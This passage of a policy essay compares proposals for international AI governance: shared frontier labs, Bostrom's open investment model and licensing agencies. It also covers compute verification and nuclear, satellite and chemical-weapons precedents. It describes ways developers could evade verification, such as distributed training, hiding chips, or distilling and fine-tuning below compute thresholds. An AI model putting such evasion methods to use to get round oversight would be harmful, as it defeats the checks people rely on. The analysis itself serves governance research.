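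Bostrom doubts that a shared lab adds much, because a "CERN for AGI" would not remove rival companies or national projects unless all capable states also signed a binding agreement to give them up. States willing to sign such an agreement, he argues, might equally agree to let one American company take the lead, with shares on sale to everybody. But he allows that states might give up their own projects more readily for a joint lab than for an American corporation. That concession matters a good deal, because a Chinese government deciding whether to close its frontier labs would presumably care whether the remaining lab answered to a council that includes China or to American courts.

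### Ownership instead of membership

Under Bostrom's model, open global investment, people and governments anywhere can buy shares in one or more AI companies. His main example has a single company, based in the United States, and no country may own more than some high limit, such as 20 per cent. The US government would promise not to nationalise the company, and might help it by buying shares or holding back its competitors. In a version with several companies, which is closer to the present, the government would not officially favour any of them.

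The shares would come in classes. For illustration, Bostrom gives class A shares one vote each, class B ten and class C a thousand. Anyone could hold class A, while B and C might go only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with C reserved for key founders. Suppose the public holds a billion class A shares and the founders hold five million of class C. The founders would then receive about half a per cent of the profits and have five sixths of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be spread widely, but nothing in the share structure ensures it.

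He defends the model's fairness with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If the US nationalised AGI and shared it equally among its citizens, who are 4.2 per cent of humanity, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96. The coefficient for world stock ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, so the open company would be slightly less unequal, and taxes on its profits would reduce inequality further.

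Both figures are close to the maximum, however, and the comparison case is an American state project. A shared lab owned equally by everyone would score zero. Bostrom accepts that a project under the UN, or an idealised version of it, would be more inclusive, but he sets it aside because today's power-holders and funders may have no reason to support it, treaties take time, and a staff from nearly 200 countries would be hard to secure. His argument for open investment over a wider regime therefore depends on feasibility, as does MacAskill's argument for his club.

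Shares also give less control than they seem to, because the American government could block products, halt development or vet the staff, whatever the shareholders wanted. Bostrom counts government oversight as half of governance, and in his main example the American government provides that oversight.

### Who gets access

Ho and colleagues argue that sharing what the lab makes is difficult because a Collaborative useful enough to change relations between states must hold systems that would be dangerous if they spread. It might have to exclude states likely to use AI in non-peaceful ways, or admit only those that accept a set of rules. They also doubt that access alone would help poor countries much, since many lack the infrastructure, training and local businesses to use it.

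MAGIC would first share scientific results from narrow systems, such as new medical treatments, because passing them on to one more country costs almost nothing. It would give access to general-purpose systems later, if they proved controllable. Brundage proposes more stages. The lab would apply its best model to problems of worldwide interest, then offer rate-limited remote use, more generous use of weaker versions, copies of weaker models in secure local data centres and, perhaps, open weights.

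| Plan | Who may join | Who makes the rules | Who handles the weights | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Any state that signs the treaty | No voting rule | Vetted staff at a closed site | All signatories |
| Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | A broad coalition, perhaps without states likely to misuse AI | Undecided | The Collaborative or its company partners | Members, especially underserved countries |
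| European lab (Centre for Future Generations) | European states and close partners, with outer tiers later | A board of member states | Lab staff, under security rules | Mainly Europe |
| Brundage | A few states and companies, eventually all countries | Wide public and government input, votes undecided | Staff of secure data centres; later, more people for weaker models | Everyone, by degrees |
| Bostrom | Anyone who can buy shares | Shareholders and the host government | The company | Shareholders, customers and governments that tax the profits |

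The five plans are most generous in sharing benefits and least specific about voting. MAGIC comes closest to an inclusive regime, but its voting rule has not been written, so we can't yet tell whether it is one. The European lab does have a decision-making body, but its membership is narrow. None of the five plans lets every member handle the model weights.

### What could start now, and what needs consent

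A coalition without the United States, China or their companies could technically and legally start a lab today, if it could buy the chips. It could build a data centre, train a capable model, and give each member remote access and one vote. The European plan is a version of this. But such a lab would probably be too far behind the American and Chinese companies to count as a frontier lab.

Other parts depend on further research. Brundage describes today's AI data centres as either large and insecure or small and secure, and says the protected areas of current chips cannot hold a frontier model. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company could reliably keep out organised criminals or its own insiders, let alone a hostile state. MAGIC also depends on "provably safe" designs, for which Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge they have little evidence beyond theory. A five-state club would face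 these problems too.

To reach the frontier, a shared lab needs the companies' weights, methods and staff. Ho and colleagues expect the companies to resist, because anyone with deep access to a model may be able to copy it. Brundage thinks some might agree, to avoid nationalisation or heavy regulation, to win contracts, or because they think it right. He suspects governments would have to relax competition law for them. A government could also compel its own companies to take part. In practice this mostly means the American government, whose approval the lab needs for chips anyway. A lab meant to be the only one of its kind, such as MAGIC, also needs China's agreement.

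## How would a universal licensing agency work?

A licensing agency would decide, directly or through national regulators, who could train frontier models, but would not build any AI itself. Companies and governments would continue to train the models with their own money, chips and staff, which avoids the biggest expense of a shared frontier lab. But the agency would have to detect unlicensed training, which a lab without a monopoly does not have to do.

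*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) outlines such a body, called an Advanced AI Governance Organization. It would write safety standards and help states put them into law. It might also check compliance if states were tempted to undercut each other. It could rely on states' own reports, as the Paris climate agreement does, or go further by auditing each state's rules or sending inspectors into large data centres. The paper warns that more intrusive checks may make it harder to get states to agree.

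In the more intrusive of two designs, the agency licenses every large training run. In the other, it certifies states whose domestic rules meet a standard, and members refuse to trade chips or AI products with uncertified states.

Jatobá, a hypothetical Brazilian company, wants to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about fifteen times as much as was used to train GPT-4. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If training runs at 40 per cent of that speed, Jatobá needs about 87,000 H100s for a hundred days.

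### Licensing each run

Jatobá applies to the agency itself. Its application might resemble those for the national licences that Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. The application would describe the training data and procedure, name the hardware, and evaluate the risks the model could pose. The agency's staff examine the application, and its board votes on it.

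The agency could copy its inspection rules from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty meant to stop large-scale training rather than license it. Signatories would accept continuous on-site checks of how declared data centres use their chips. If inspectors could not tell whether chips were doing forbidden work, the operator would have to switch them off, and the inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

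Suppose that in the ninth week inspectors find Jatobá has already used more computation than its licence allows, and the agency withdraws the licence. If Brazil enforces the decision, the agency needs to do nothing more. If Brazil backs its company, the agency needs some way to put pressure on Brazil. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the usual model for such an agency, has trouble doing this.

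*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the IAEA's "safeguards" as checks that keep states from diverting nuclear technology to military use. The IAEA tracks nuclear material and inspects sites. After the Gulf War exposed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, it also began to consider information from national intelligence services. When it finds a violation, it can only refer the case to the UN Security Council. Military action has sometimes followed, but Trager and colleagues call the process highly politicized and too slow for AI. Another weakness is that the United States and China could each veto action against themselves.

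Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspectors verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. An AI agency that copied this rule would inspect every country except those with frontier AI, and so would in effect enforce a restrictive regime. An inclusive agency would have to inspect those countries too.

The leaders could worry that inspectors would carry their methods home, as people believe happened with nuclear technology through the IAEA. They would also have reason to object to a board that voted on every run, because members could vote to delay runs, as Brundage fears could happen in a shared lab.

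### Certifying states

Trager and colleagues designed certification largely to avoid that problem. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would examine Brazil and would never need to examine Jatobá.

To earn a certificate, Brazil would need laws that meet the international standard and a regulator able to enforce them. The sample standard has three kinds of licence:

- one for each frontier model above a threshold, for which they suggest 10^24 FLOP;
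- one for companies that train on a large scale;
- one for data centres above some size, perhaps 1,000 high-end chips, which may not rent computing power to unlicensed companies or projects and must account for every chip they buy.

Jatobá sends its application to the Brazilian regulator, which checks that the company is running the approved project on the approved hardware. The IAIO audits the regulator, and Jatobá's methods stay in Brazil. A country too small to build such a regulator could ask the IAIO to do the technical checking, and its own courts would impose any penalties.

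If Jatobá exceeds its licence, Brazil punishes it. If Brazil doesn't, the IAIO withdraws Brazil's certificate. Other members then stop importing products whose supply chains include Brazilian AI, and may stop selling Brazil advanced chips. This penalty doesn't need a Security Council vote, but it would also hurt Brazilian firms that have no connection to Jatobá, such as one that makes crop-planning software.

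Civil aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well states oversee their airlines, airports and air traffic services. If it finds a serious weakness, it can record a "significant safety concern", but it leaves grounding planes to other governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can bar airlines from countries that fall short of ICAO standards. ICAO also helps states improve. After an audit of the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

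Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain a lot of the fall. States with very different politics have also kept using the same audits, which is a more modest point in the model's favour. China recognises foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet ICAO standards.

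ICAO's members choose whether to punish a state that falls short of its standards. Trager and colleagues consider a stricter rule, under which a state could hold a certificate only if its own law already contained trade bans against offenders. Normally each country hopes that others will take on the burden of punishing an offender. With the bans already in law, governments would have to act to avoid punishing it. The rule would be fragile, however, because one large market leaving might lead others to leave too.

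The trade bans would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer can turn away an unsafe aircraft but can't tell by looking at a tractor whether its designers used an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export rules would have to evolve.

The other problem is military AI, which the certificate excludes because Trager and colleagues expect arms control to take longer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) also excludes defence, because many AI laws exempt it and the rules that do apply are often unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether a rule exists. If the Brazilian defence ministry took over Jatobá's run, the regime would no longer cover it. An agency that licensed every run could in principle include military ones, though armies would resist this more than anyone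 else.

### Versions since 2023

Later proposals mostly keep certification but focus more on chips. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor national regimes, and states without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. Controlling chips is simpler than tracing AI through a tractor's supply chain, because chips are physical goods that few companies make. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that would require audits above a computing threshold, with a network of national AI safety institutes overseeing them.

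The proposed thresholds vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numbers. All four would ban training above a limit, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Three of them would also license or monitor training above a lower limit, between 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP. Jatobá's run would need a licence under two of the four and would be illegal under the other two.

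The United States already runs its own licensing system. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), it tightened controls on advanced chips bound for China in October 2022 and later extended restrictions to other places. In 2026 it required a licence for access to a specialised frontier model, and a letter of 26 June exempted some trusted partners. So governments already use the kind of trade restrictions on which certification depends, but in this case one government sets the conditions and the states that must meet them have no vote.

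### What inspectors could check

Both designs depend on somebody being able to tell what a data centre is doing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines what states could check about each other under deliberately difficult assumptions. For example, it assumes that developers could spread training over many small sites with little loss, and that better algorithms would quickly let them do more with the same amount of computing.

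| Kind of agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips or knowledge of risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

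A licensing agency needs what the third row of the table describes. A shared frontier lab needs only the first row, unless it comes with a ban on rivals, in which case it needs the third too. Certifying regulators could begin sooner than licensing training runs, because auditors can examine a regulator's laws, staff and records with existing methods. But the auditors would be relying on the regulator's honesty, and a government that wanted its company to win might deceive them.

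Harack and colleagues describe how a company could prove what it had done without revealing its secrets. While Jatobá trains its model, security features in the chips, or special devices on the cables between them, turn the code and data into short strings called cryptographic commitments. Nobody can read the data from a string, but if Jatobá altered the data afterwards, it would no longer match the string. Jatobá later loads the code and data into a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. The computers there confirm the match and run the agreed tests, and the inspectors receive only the results.

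Some leading chips already have suitable security features. The cable devices need more research, but with a focused effort they might be designed and installed in as little as several months. Adding new features to the chips would take years.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe other kinds of evidence in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Power meters could show whether the work a company declares accounts for all the electricity its chips use. Whistleblower schemes, interviews and national intelligence need little new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work if staff were loyal. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent checks, but they expect that people could evade the technical ones until research advances a good deal.

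The technology hadn't changed much by 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates each mechanism for readiness and for usefulness to a treaty. It finds that most of the useful ones still need research or are speculative, and that those ready today have limited use for a treaty. Harack and colleagues also assumed political will in their five-year estimate, and a government that didn't want an agreement could keep one unverifiable by not funding the research.

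Inspectors would also need to find data centres they don't know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that tracking chips from the factory onwards works better for this than searching for hidden buildings. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips. A registry could record where each new chip goes, and inspectors could visit and count the chips. Chips sold before the registry began would be harder to find.

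The possible size of a secret project therefore matters. The LessWrong post *is a pause enforceable new paper out* estimates that a ban looks enforceable if a forbidden run needs more than about 10,000 H100s or their equivalent. Efforts to hide the chips could raise that number, and even a secret site with 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out with complete confidence.

Ten thousand chips, on the same assumptions as for Jatobá, would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days, somewhat more than GPT-4 needed. Jatobá's run is nearly nine times larger and would be difficult to hide. But about 290 chips could reach the 10^24 threshold that Trager and colleagues suggested in the same time, so an agency that adopted it would require licences for many runs it could not detect. The agency could probably police frontier runs much better than those just below the frontier.

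A cheater might also spread its chips across many sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that such a network would need tens of thousands of small sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that someone would probably reveal it. Under the treaty it discusses, the United States and China could also demand inspections of suspicious places. This argument is reasonable for a very large network but less reassuring for a small one run by people who believe in the project.

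Some developers could avoid needing a licence without hiding anything. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing computing thresholds, including the EU's 10^25 FLOP, count only training, and repeats a list by Pistillo and Villalobos of four ways to get frontier capabilities while staying below such a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or let the finished model do far more computation on each question, which adds no training. Pistillo and Villalobos also describe training a large "teacher" model that the developer never releases and using it to produce a smaller model for sale. Requiring a licence for every large training run would cover the teacher, whereas rules that apply only to products on the market would miss it. To catch the other methods, the agency would have to test what models can do as well as count operations.

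How much doubt to tolerate is a political question. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recalls the nuclear test-ban talks, in which the two sides named different numbers of inspections. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a technical expert's estimate. The treaty they signed left out underground tests, which required intrusive checks. An AI agency could end up in the same position, licensing the large training runs that everyone can see and leaving other runs unlicensed. Whether that would be a failure depends on how dangerous the unlicensed runs are.

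### How many states would have to join?

The agency would need only a few members to cover nearly all frontier training, because frontier labs and chipmaking are concentrated in a few countries. The United States, China and the main chipmaking states would be enough. If the United States or China stayed out, 180 other members would not make up for it. Trager, Kreps and Harack accordingly suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that the IAIO could begin "with just a few major players" and let its trade rules attract the rest.

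Leaving states out could create havens, but chip exporters can close most of them without the havens' consent. If Jatobá moved to a country that licenses nothing, it would still need 87,000 chips. If every exporter refused to sell to uncertified countries, Jatobá could get them only by smuggling, from old stock, or from a country with its own chip industry.

That answer gets weaker over time. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, a model equal to Jatobá's would cost a hundredth as much after four years, and it would need only about 900 chips if the whole saving came from using less computation. By then dozens of countries could be havens. The number of members the agency needs therefore depends on its purpose. A small group can oversee the most capable systems of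 the day for as long as those systems stay expensive to build. But if the agency is supposed to keep everyone from building models above a fixed level of danger, it will eventually need almost every country to join.

Wide membership also affects legitimacy, because the agency would in effect govern uncertified states as well as its members. Trager and colleagues concede that a club of aligned countries could start faster and share information more freely, but would have less legitimacy and get less compliance from countries outside it. Ho and colleagues add that a club may find it harder to recruit other countries later.

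A negotiation among many countries can be quick, although MacAskill assumes otherwise when he argues for a small founding group. In late 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that created ICAO. They were mostly wartime allies and neutrals, though, and none had to open its most valuable laboratories to inspection.

As with a shared lab, whether a small agency can grow into an inclusive regime depends on the terms for newcomers. Those terms are in doubt because, in a footnote to the IAIO proposal, Trager and colleagues expect a certificate to be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, since present export controls also depend on other factors. If Brazil met every standard and still couldn't buy chips because it was too close to China, it would be a member on worse terms than the exporters. An agency that allowed this would have many of the effects of a club,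 despite its inclusive procedures. The founders would have to promise that certified states could buy chips, perhaps with narrow exceptions, and it isn't clear that the United States would agree.

Voting raises a smaller version of the same problem. Trager and colleagues want frontier states, other states, technical experts and civil society on the IAIO's board, and suggest reserving some seats for the states with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for the ten members most advanced in atomic technology. Any country can in principle qualify for a reserved seat, so this is fairer than MacAskill's built-in American majority, but small countries would still need enough of the remaining seats to have a real say.

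### Equal rules and unequal developers

Even under equal rules, very few applicants could afford to train frontier AI. At the costs Belfield expects, Paraguay's companies would not be training it even if the country had a faultless regulator, a certificate and a seat on the board. The licences would go to the American and Chinese companies that lead now. Strict safety requirements might also protect those companies from competition, since a company with thousands of employees can handle paperwork that could put a newcomer out of business.

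This objection is correct about who would get licences, but the agency could still be better than a club. A club would forbid Paraguay to build frontier AI even if it raised the money, alone or with Brazil and Argentina. Under a licensing agency, Paraguay or the group could apply. Costs also change, so a country that can't afford a training run in 2026 may be able to in 2032. More importantly, Paraguay would have a say in what the rich developers may do. It is exposed to the risks of their models whether or not it builds any, so a vote on the safety standard would be useful to it even if it never got a licence.

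But the vote wouldn't give Paraguay much of what AI produces. Ho and colleagues write that private developers may serve poorer countries badly because their systems may not work well in local languages, their prices may be too high, and they may refuse the deep access others need to adapt a model. A safety licence doesn't solve these problems. Trager and colleagues would also have the IAIO, or a separate organisation, share safe AI and its benefits. The agency could also attach conditions to its licences, such as capped prices for hospitals and schools in poorer member states. Developers would presumably fight such conditions, and the states where they pay taxes might too.

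## What happened when inclusive control of other technologies was tried?

In March 1946, a US State Department committee proposed an atomic energy organisation that would serve as both a shared laboratory and a licensing agency. The plan failed, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that people who study AI governance tend to draw cautionary lessons from it. Most countries joined later efforts to bring satellites and chemical weapons under common rules.

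### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan

The committee's report is named for Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of it. He and his colleagues rejected the idea of letting each country develop atomic energy while inspectors checked that nobody built bombs, because they thought inspection alone would never be enough.

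The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could produce material for bombs. It would also research weapons, because a body that only policed others would not know enough to recognise new threats. Countries could run their own power stations under its licence, using fuel that they believed nobody could turn into a bomb. A national plant for making bomb material would then break the rules, whatever its stated purpose.

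The report also allowed for the arrangement's collapse. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no single country would be left with all of them. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that the consultants expected a government that seized a plant to need about a year to make a threatening number of bombs. Other countries could use that year to respond.

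President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, so he changed it. Five days after his speech, Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet counterproposal. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) summarise the original report, Baruch's version and the Soviet counterproposal in *International Control of Powerful Technology*.

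| | Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work | The Authority owns the mines and plants | The Authority owns or manages the most dangerous work; private firms may mine and refine | Stays with states, which promise not to make atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Handed over in stages, with no date for ending production | Destroyed once controls work, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
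| Violators | Not specified | Swift and certain punishment, possibly atomic attack | Each state punishes offenders under its own law |
| Security Council veto | Not discussed | Does not protect violators | Applies |

At the end of December 1946, ten of the Commission's twelve members approved a report based largely on the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so the report was not put into effect. In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution endorsing the Commission's reports, and the General Assembly approved the majority plan by 40 to 6 in a non-binding vote. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

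The plan always had broad support among the governments that voted on it, but it needed the consent of one particular state, however many others agreed.

### Could a fairer offer have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would probably have been enough. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed Soviet military targets to it. Only the United States had bombs, so any order of steps would have left one side exposed. Stalin also seems to have already decided to build a bomb. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, he began a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan.

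Soviet cables from the autumn of 1946 show that the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, wanted to add permanent international control, with inspectors, to the Soviet position, and that Stalin agreed. But Molotov was responding to American criticism that the Soviet proposals lacked such control, and the cables don't show that either man wanted a deal. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and thought Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his.

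Other people blame the terms. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that the plan required it to show both first. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since Washington could have taken the information and abandoned the process with little harm to itself. The Security Council veto, the subject of the public quarrel, was much less useful, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Council decided.

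Oppenheimer later called the American plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". In *The Race to Nonproliferation*, Summerscales (2026) quotes Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos, who thinks it was "pretty well accepted" that the Soviets would refuse. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a view that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda, but they suggest more ordinary motives, including vanity, caution and a wish to protect private industry.

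Calling the Baruch Plan "meant to fail" is probably too strong. Baruch's team thought its offer was the best the United States could safely make, and it preferred no deal to a weaker one, partly because it expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four.

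So the Soviet Union would probably have rejected even a fairer plan, and the United States never offered one. In Lawford-Smith's terms, nobody in 1946 took the available action most likely to succeed. We can learn a lot about Stalin from the episode, but rather little about how well a serious attempt at international control can do.

Zaidi and Dafoe list large changes that might have made agreement possible, including Stalin dying in 1945 and the two sides being roughly equal in power, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. Power is closer to equal in the case of AI, since the United States and China both already train advanced models.

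They also draw a more hopeful lesson, which is that a leading power may at least consider giving up sole control of a powerful technology. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, officially proposed handing the technology to an international body. Some hard-headed officials supported the idea, though often weakly and briefly. All that survived of it was the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957.

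### Intelsat: a club that opened

MacAskill's model for his club, the satellite organisation Intelsat, began with a small group of American allies and later opened to nearly everyone.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the United States shared a system it could have built alone. The Kennedy administration wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and satellites needed ground stations on foreign soil. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a system that served only rich countries. Congress created a company, COMSAT, in August 1962 to work with other nations. Within a month, officials had decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations, because they feared the Soviet Union would stall the talks and expected poorer countries to want one vote each.

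The interim agreement of August 1964 allocated votes by expected use of the system, which gave the United States a little over 60 per cent. Newcomers could never hold more than 17 per cent between them, and the American share could not fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent from other members, so the United States had to win some European support. If a dispute over matters such as budgets or launches lasted 60 days, the extra votes required fell to 8.5 per cent, the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. The Europeans could therefore delay those decisions but not block them permanently.

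The Europeans had considered building a rival system but realised they couldn't, so they accepted American control in return for a promise that the members would negotiate a permanent agreement. It would be open to every state in the International Telecommunication Union, and everyone who joined would help make policy.

Those talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, when Intelsat had about 80 members. The agreement capped the American vote at 40 per cent and ended COMSAT's management of the system after a transition. It also created an assembly in which each country had one vote, but the board that ran daily business still voted by share.

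This club did open up, but conditions favored it. The founders had written a duty to renegotiate into the first agreement. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans thought they would bargain from a stronger position later. New members also made the system more useful to existing ones, because a telephone network is worth more when it reaches more places.

An AI club might have none of these advantages except the written promise to renegotiate. MacAskill's draft sets a deadline for a permanent arrangement, but Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance grows over time, which could happen if AI speeds up AI research. The promise would be worth less if the United States expected to need the other members less each year.

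Nobody tried a wider negotiation before founding Intelsat, so its history can't show that only clubs get started. American officials ruled this out within weeks, partly because a wider body would have given them fewer votes. A wide negotiation had succeeded in 1944, creating the International Civil Aviation Organization.

Intelsat also demanded less of its rivals than an AI regime would, since it could gain wide membership without stopping determined outsiders from building satellites. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Armed forces kept their own classified satellites. The 1964 agreement ruled out separate systems, but the 1973 agreement included a procedure for setting them up, and by the 1980s regional networks were competing with Intelsat. Its members privatised it in 2001.

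### The Chemical Weapons Convention

In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed global risks before and so must now do the same for AI. Üzümcü used to head the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Among arms-control treaties, the convention is the best evidence for their argument.

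The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession, and it had no means of enforcement. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, took effect in April 1997 and now has 193 members. Egypt and North Korea never joined, and Israel signed but did not ratify. Members may not develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons. The same ban applies to every member, whereas the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty treats five states as legitimate owners of nuclear weapons.

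Each member declares its weapons and the relevant parts of its chemical industry. OPCW inspectors oversaw the destruction of declared weapons and routinely visit private factories. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice. Each member has one vote in the organisation's conference, and important decisions need two thirds of the votes cast if members cannot reach consensus. Since 2000, members have been barred from trading certain listed chemicals with non-members, which gives a country with a chemical industry a good reason to join.

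Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, of which Russia had about 40,000 and the United States about 28,000. Russia finished destroying its stock in 2017. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline.

The two largest owners of chemical weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union, accepted the same ban as everyone else because both had nuclear weapons, their generals found gas awkward to use, and they had already agreed in 1990 to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. The United States had wanted to keep 2 per cent of its stock until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush gave up that demand, along with the right to retaliate with gas. Truman had written to Baruch, about nuclear weapons, that the United States should not "throw away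 our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. Bush was willing to give up chemical weapons without that assurance, but the United States still had nuclear ones.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has not stopped every violation. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Britain blames Russia for poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent in March 2018, which Russia denies. The poisoning came less than a year after Russia said it had destroyed all its chemical weapons. In the treaty's first 25 years, no state demanded a challenge inspection.

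The response to chemical attacks in Syria is evidence against the argument that wide regimes become deadlocked, because the OPCW, which includes almost every country, acted after the UN Security Council could not. In November 2017 Russia used its Council veto to end the mandate of the investigators who were identifying the attackers. The following June the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24, over Russian opposition, to let the organisation identify attackers itself. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

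The Chemical Weapons Convention can survive some cheating because a hidden stock of sarin, though terrible, would not let its owner dominate other states. An AI regime could tolerate the same rate of cheating only if a secret training run would do similarly limited harm. If a single run could give its owner a decisive advantage, the regime would need much better detection than the OPCW has ever had.

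### What the cases can prove about AI

People choose historical cases knowing how they ended, so someone who wants to show that equal rules can work can cite the chemical treaty and leave out the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. That convention also has nearly universal membership and bans the same weapons for every member, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and ran a large secret weapons programme anyway. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, and the negotiations collapsed. Biological work can take place in small laboratories that look like any others, so in that respect biological weapons may resemble AI more closely than chemical weapons do.

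Aviation alone provides both kinds of example. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) discusses Waqar Zaidi's history of campaigns to put aviation and atomic energy under international organisations. Some campaigners wanted civil aviation to bring countries closer together and an international air force to keep the peace. Civil aviation did get an international organisation, but governments kept control of their bombers.

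In these examples, governments accepted common rules when they could do without the technology, or when joining gave them more than building alone. They refused when they thought the technology would decide wars. Whether they would accept common rules for frontier AI therefore depends largely on which of these descriptions they believe fits it. Zaidi and Dafoe think agreement may be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, because extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate, whereas AI's strategic value has no obvious plateau. But a government that feared losing control of its own AI would have a reason to restrict it that Truman did not have with the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that such risks are harder to see than a destroyed city.

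These cases can't tell us how likely inclusive control of AI is to succeed. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the atomic negotiations as a single observation that one large shock could have changed, and they advise readers to study how people behaved at each stage instead of relying on the outcome. The chemical treaty is also a single observation. It refutes the claim that great powers never accept intrusive inspection on equal terms, but it doesn't show that they are likely to accept it for AI.

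Private ownership weakens the comparison with 1946. States controlled and paid for atomic research then, whereas companies lead AI research now and may continue it whatever governments agree. The other cases suggest that this problem is manageable. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because its trade rules would have hurt them if the United States had stayed out. But they earned their money from fertiliser and plastics, which the treaty allowed, while a frontier AI company sells what an agency would restrict. COMSAT is a closer precedent, since Congress gave the international satellite business to a new company although AT&T was ahead in much of the technology. However, Congress acted before AT&T had customers who relied on a working satellite system.

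The historical timetables were also slow. Negotiators spent more than a decade on the chemical treaty, and destruction then took another 26 years. Intelsat took eight and a half years to move from its interim agreement to its permanent one. At the rate Ho and colleagues cited, the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance would fall almost 18,000-fold over that period. The trend may not last, but an AI agreement with a review date as distant as Intelsat's in 1964 could end up regulating a technology that almost any country could afford to build. Its founders would need to schedule revisions within months or a couple of years.

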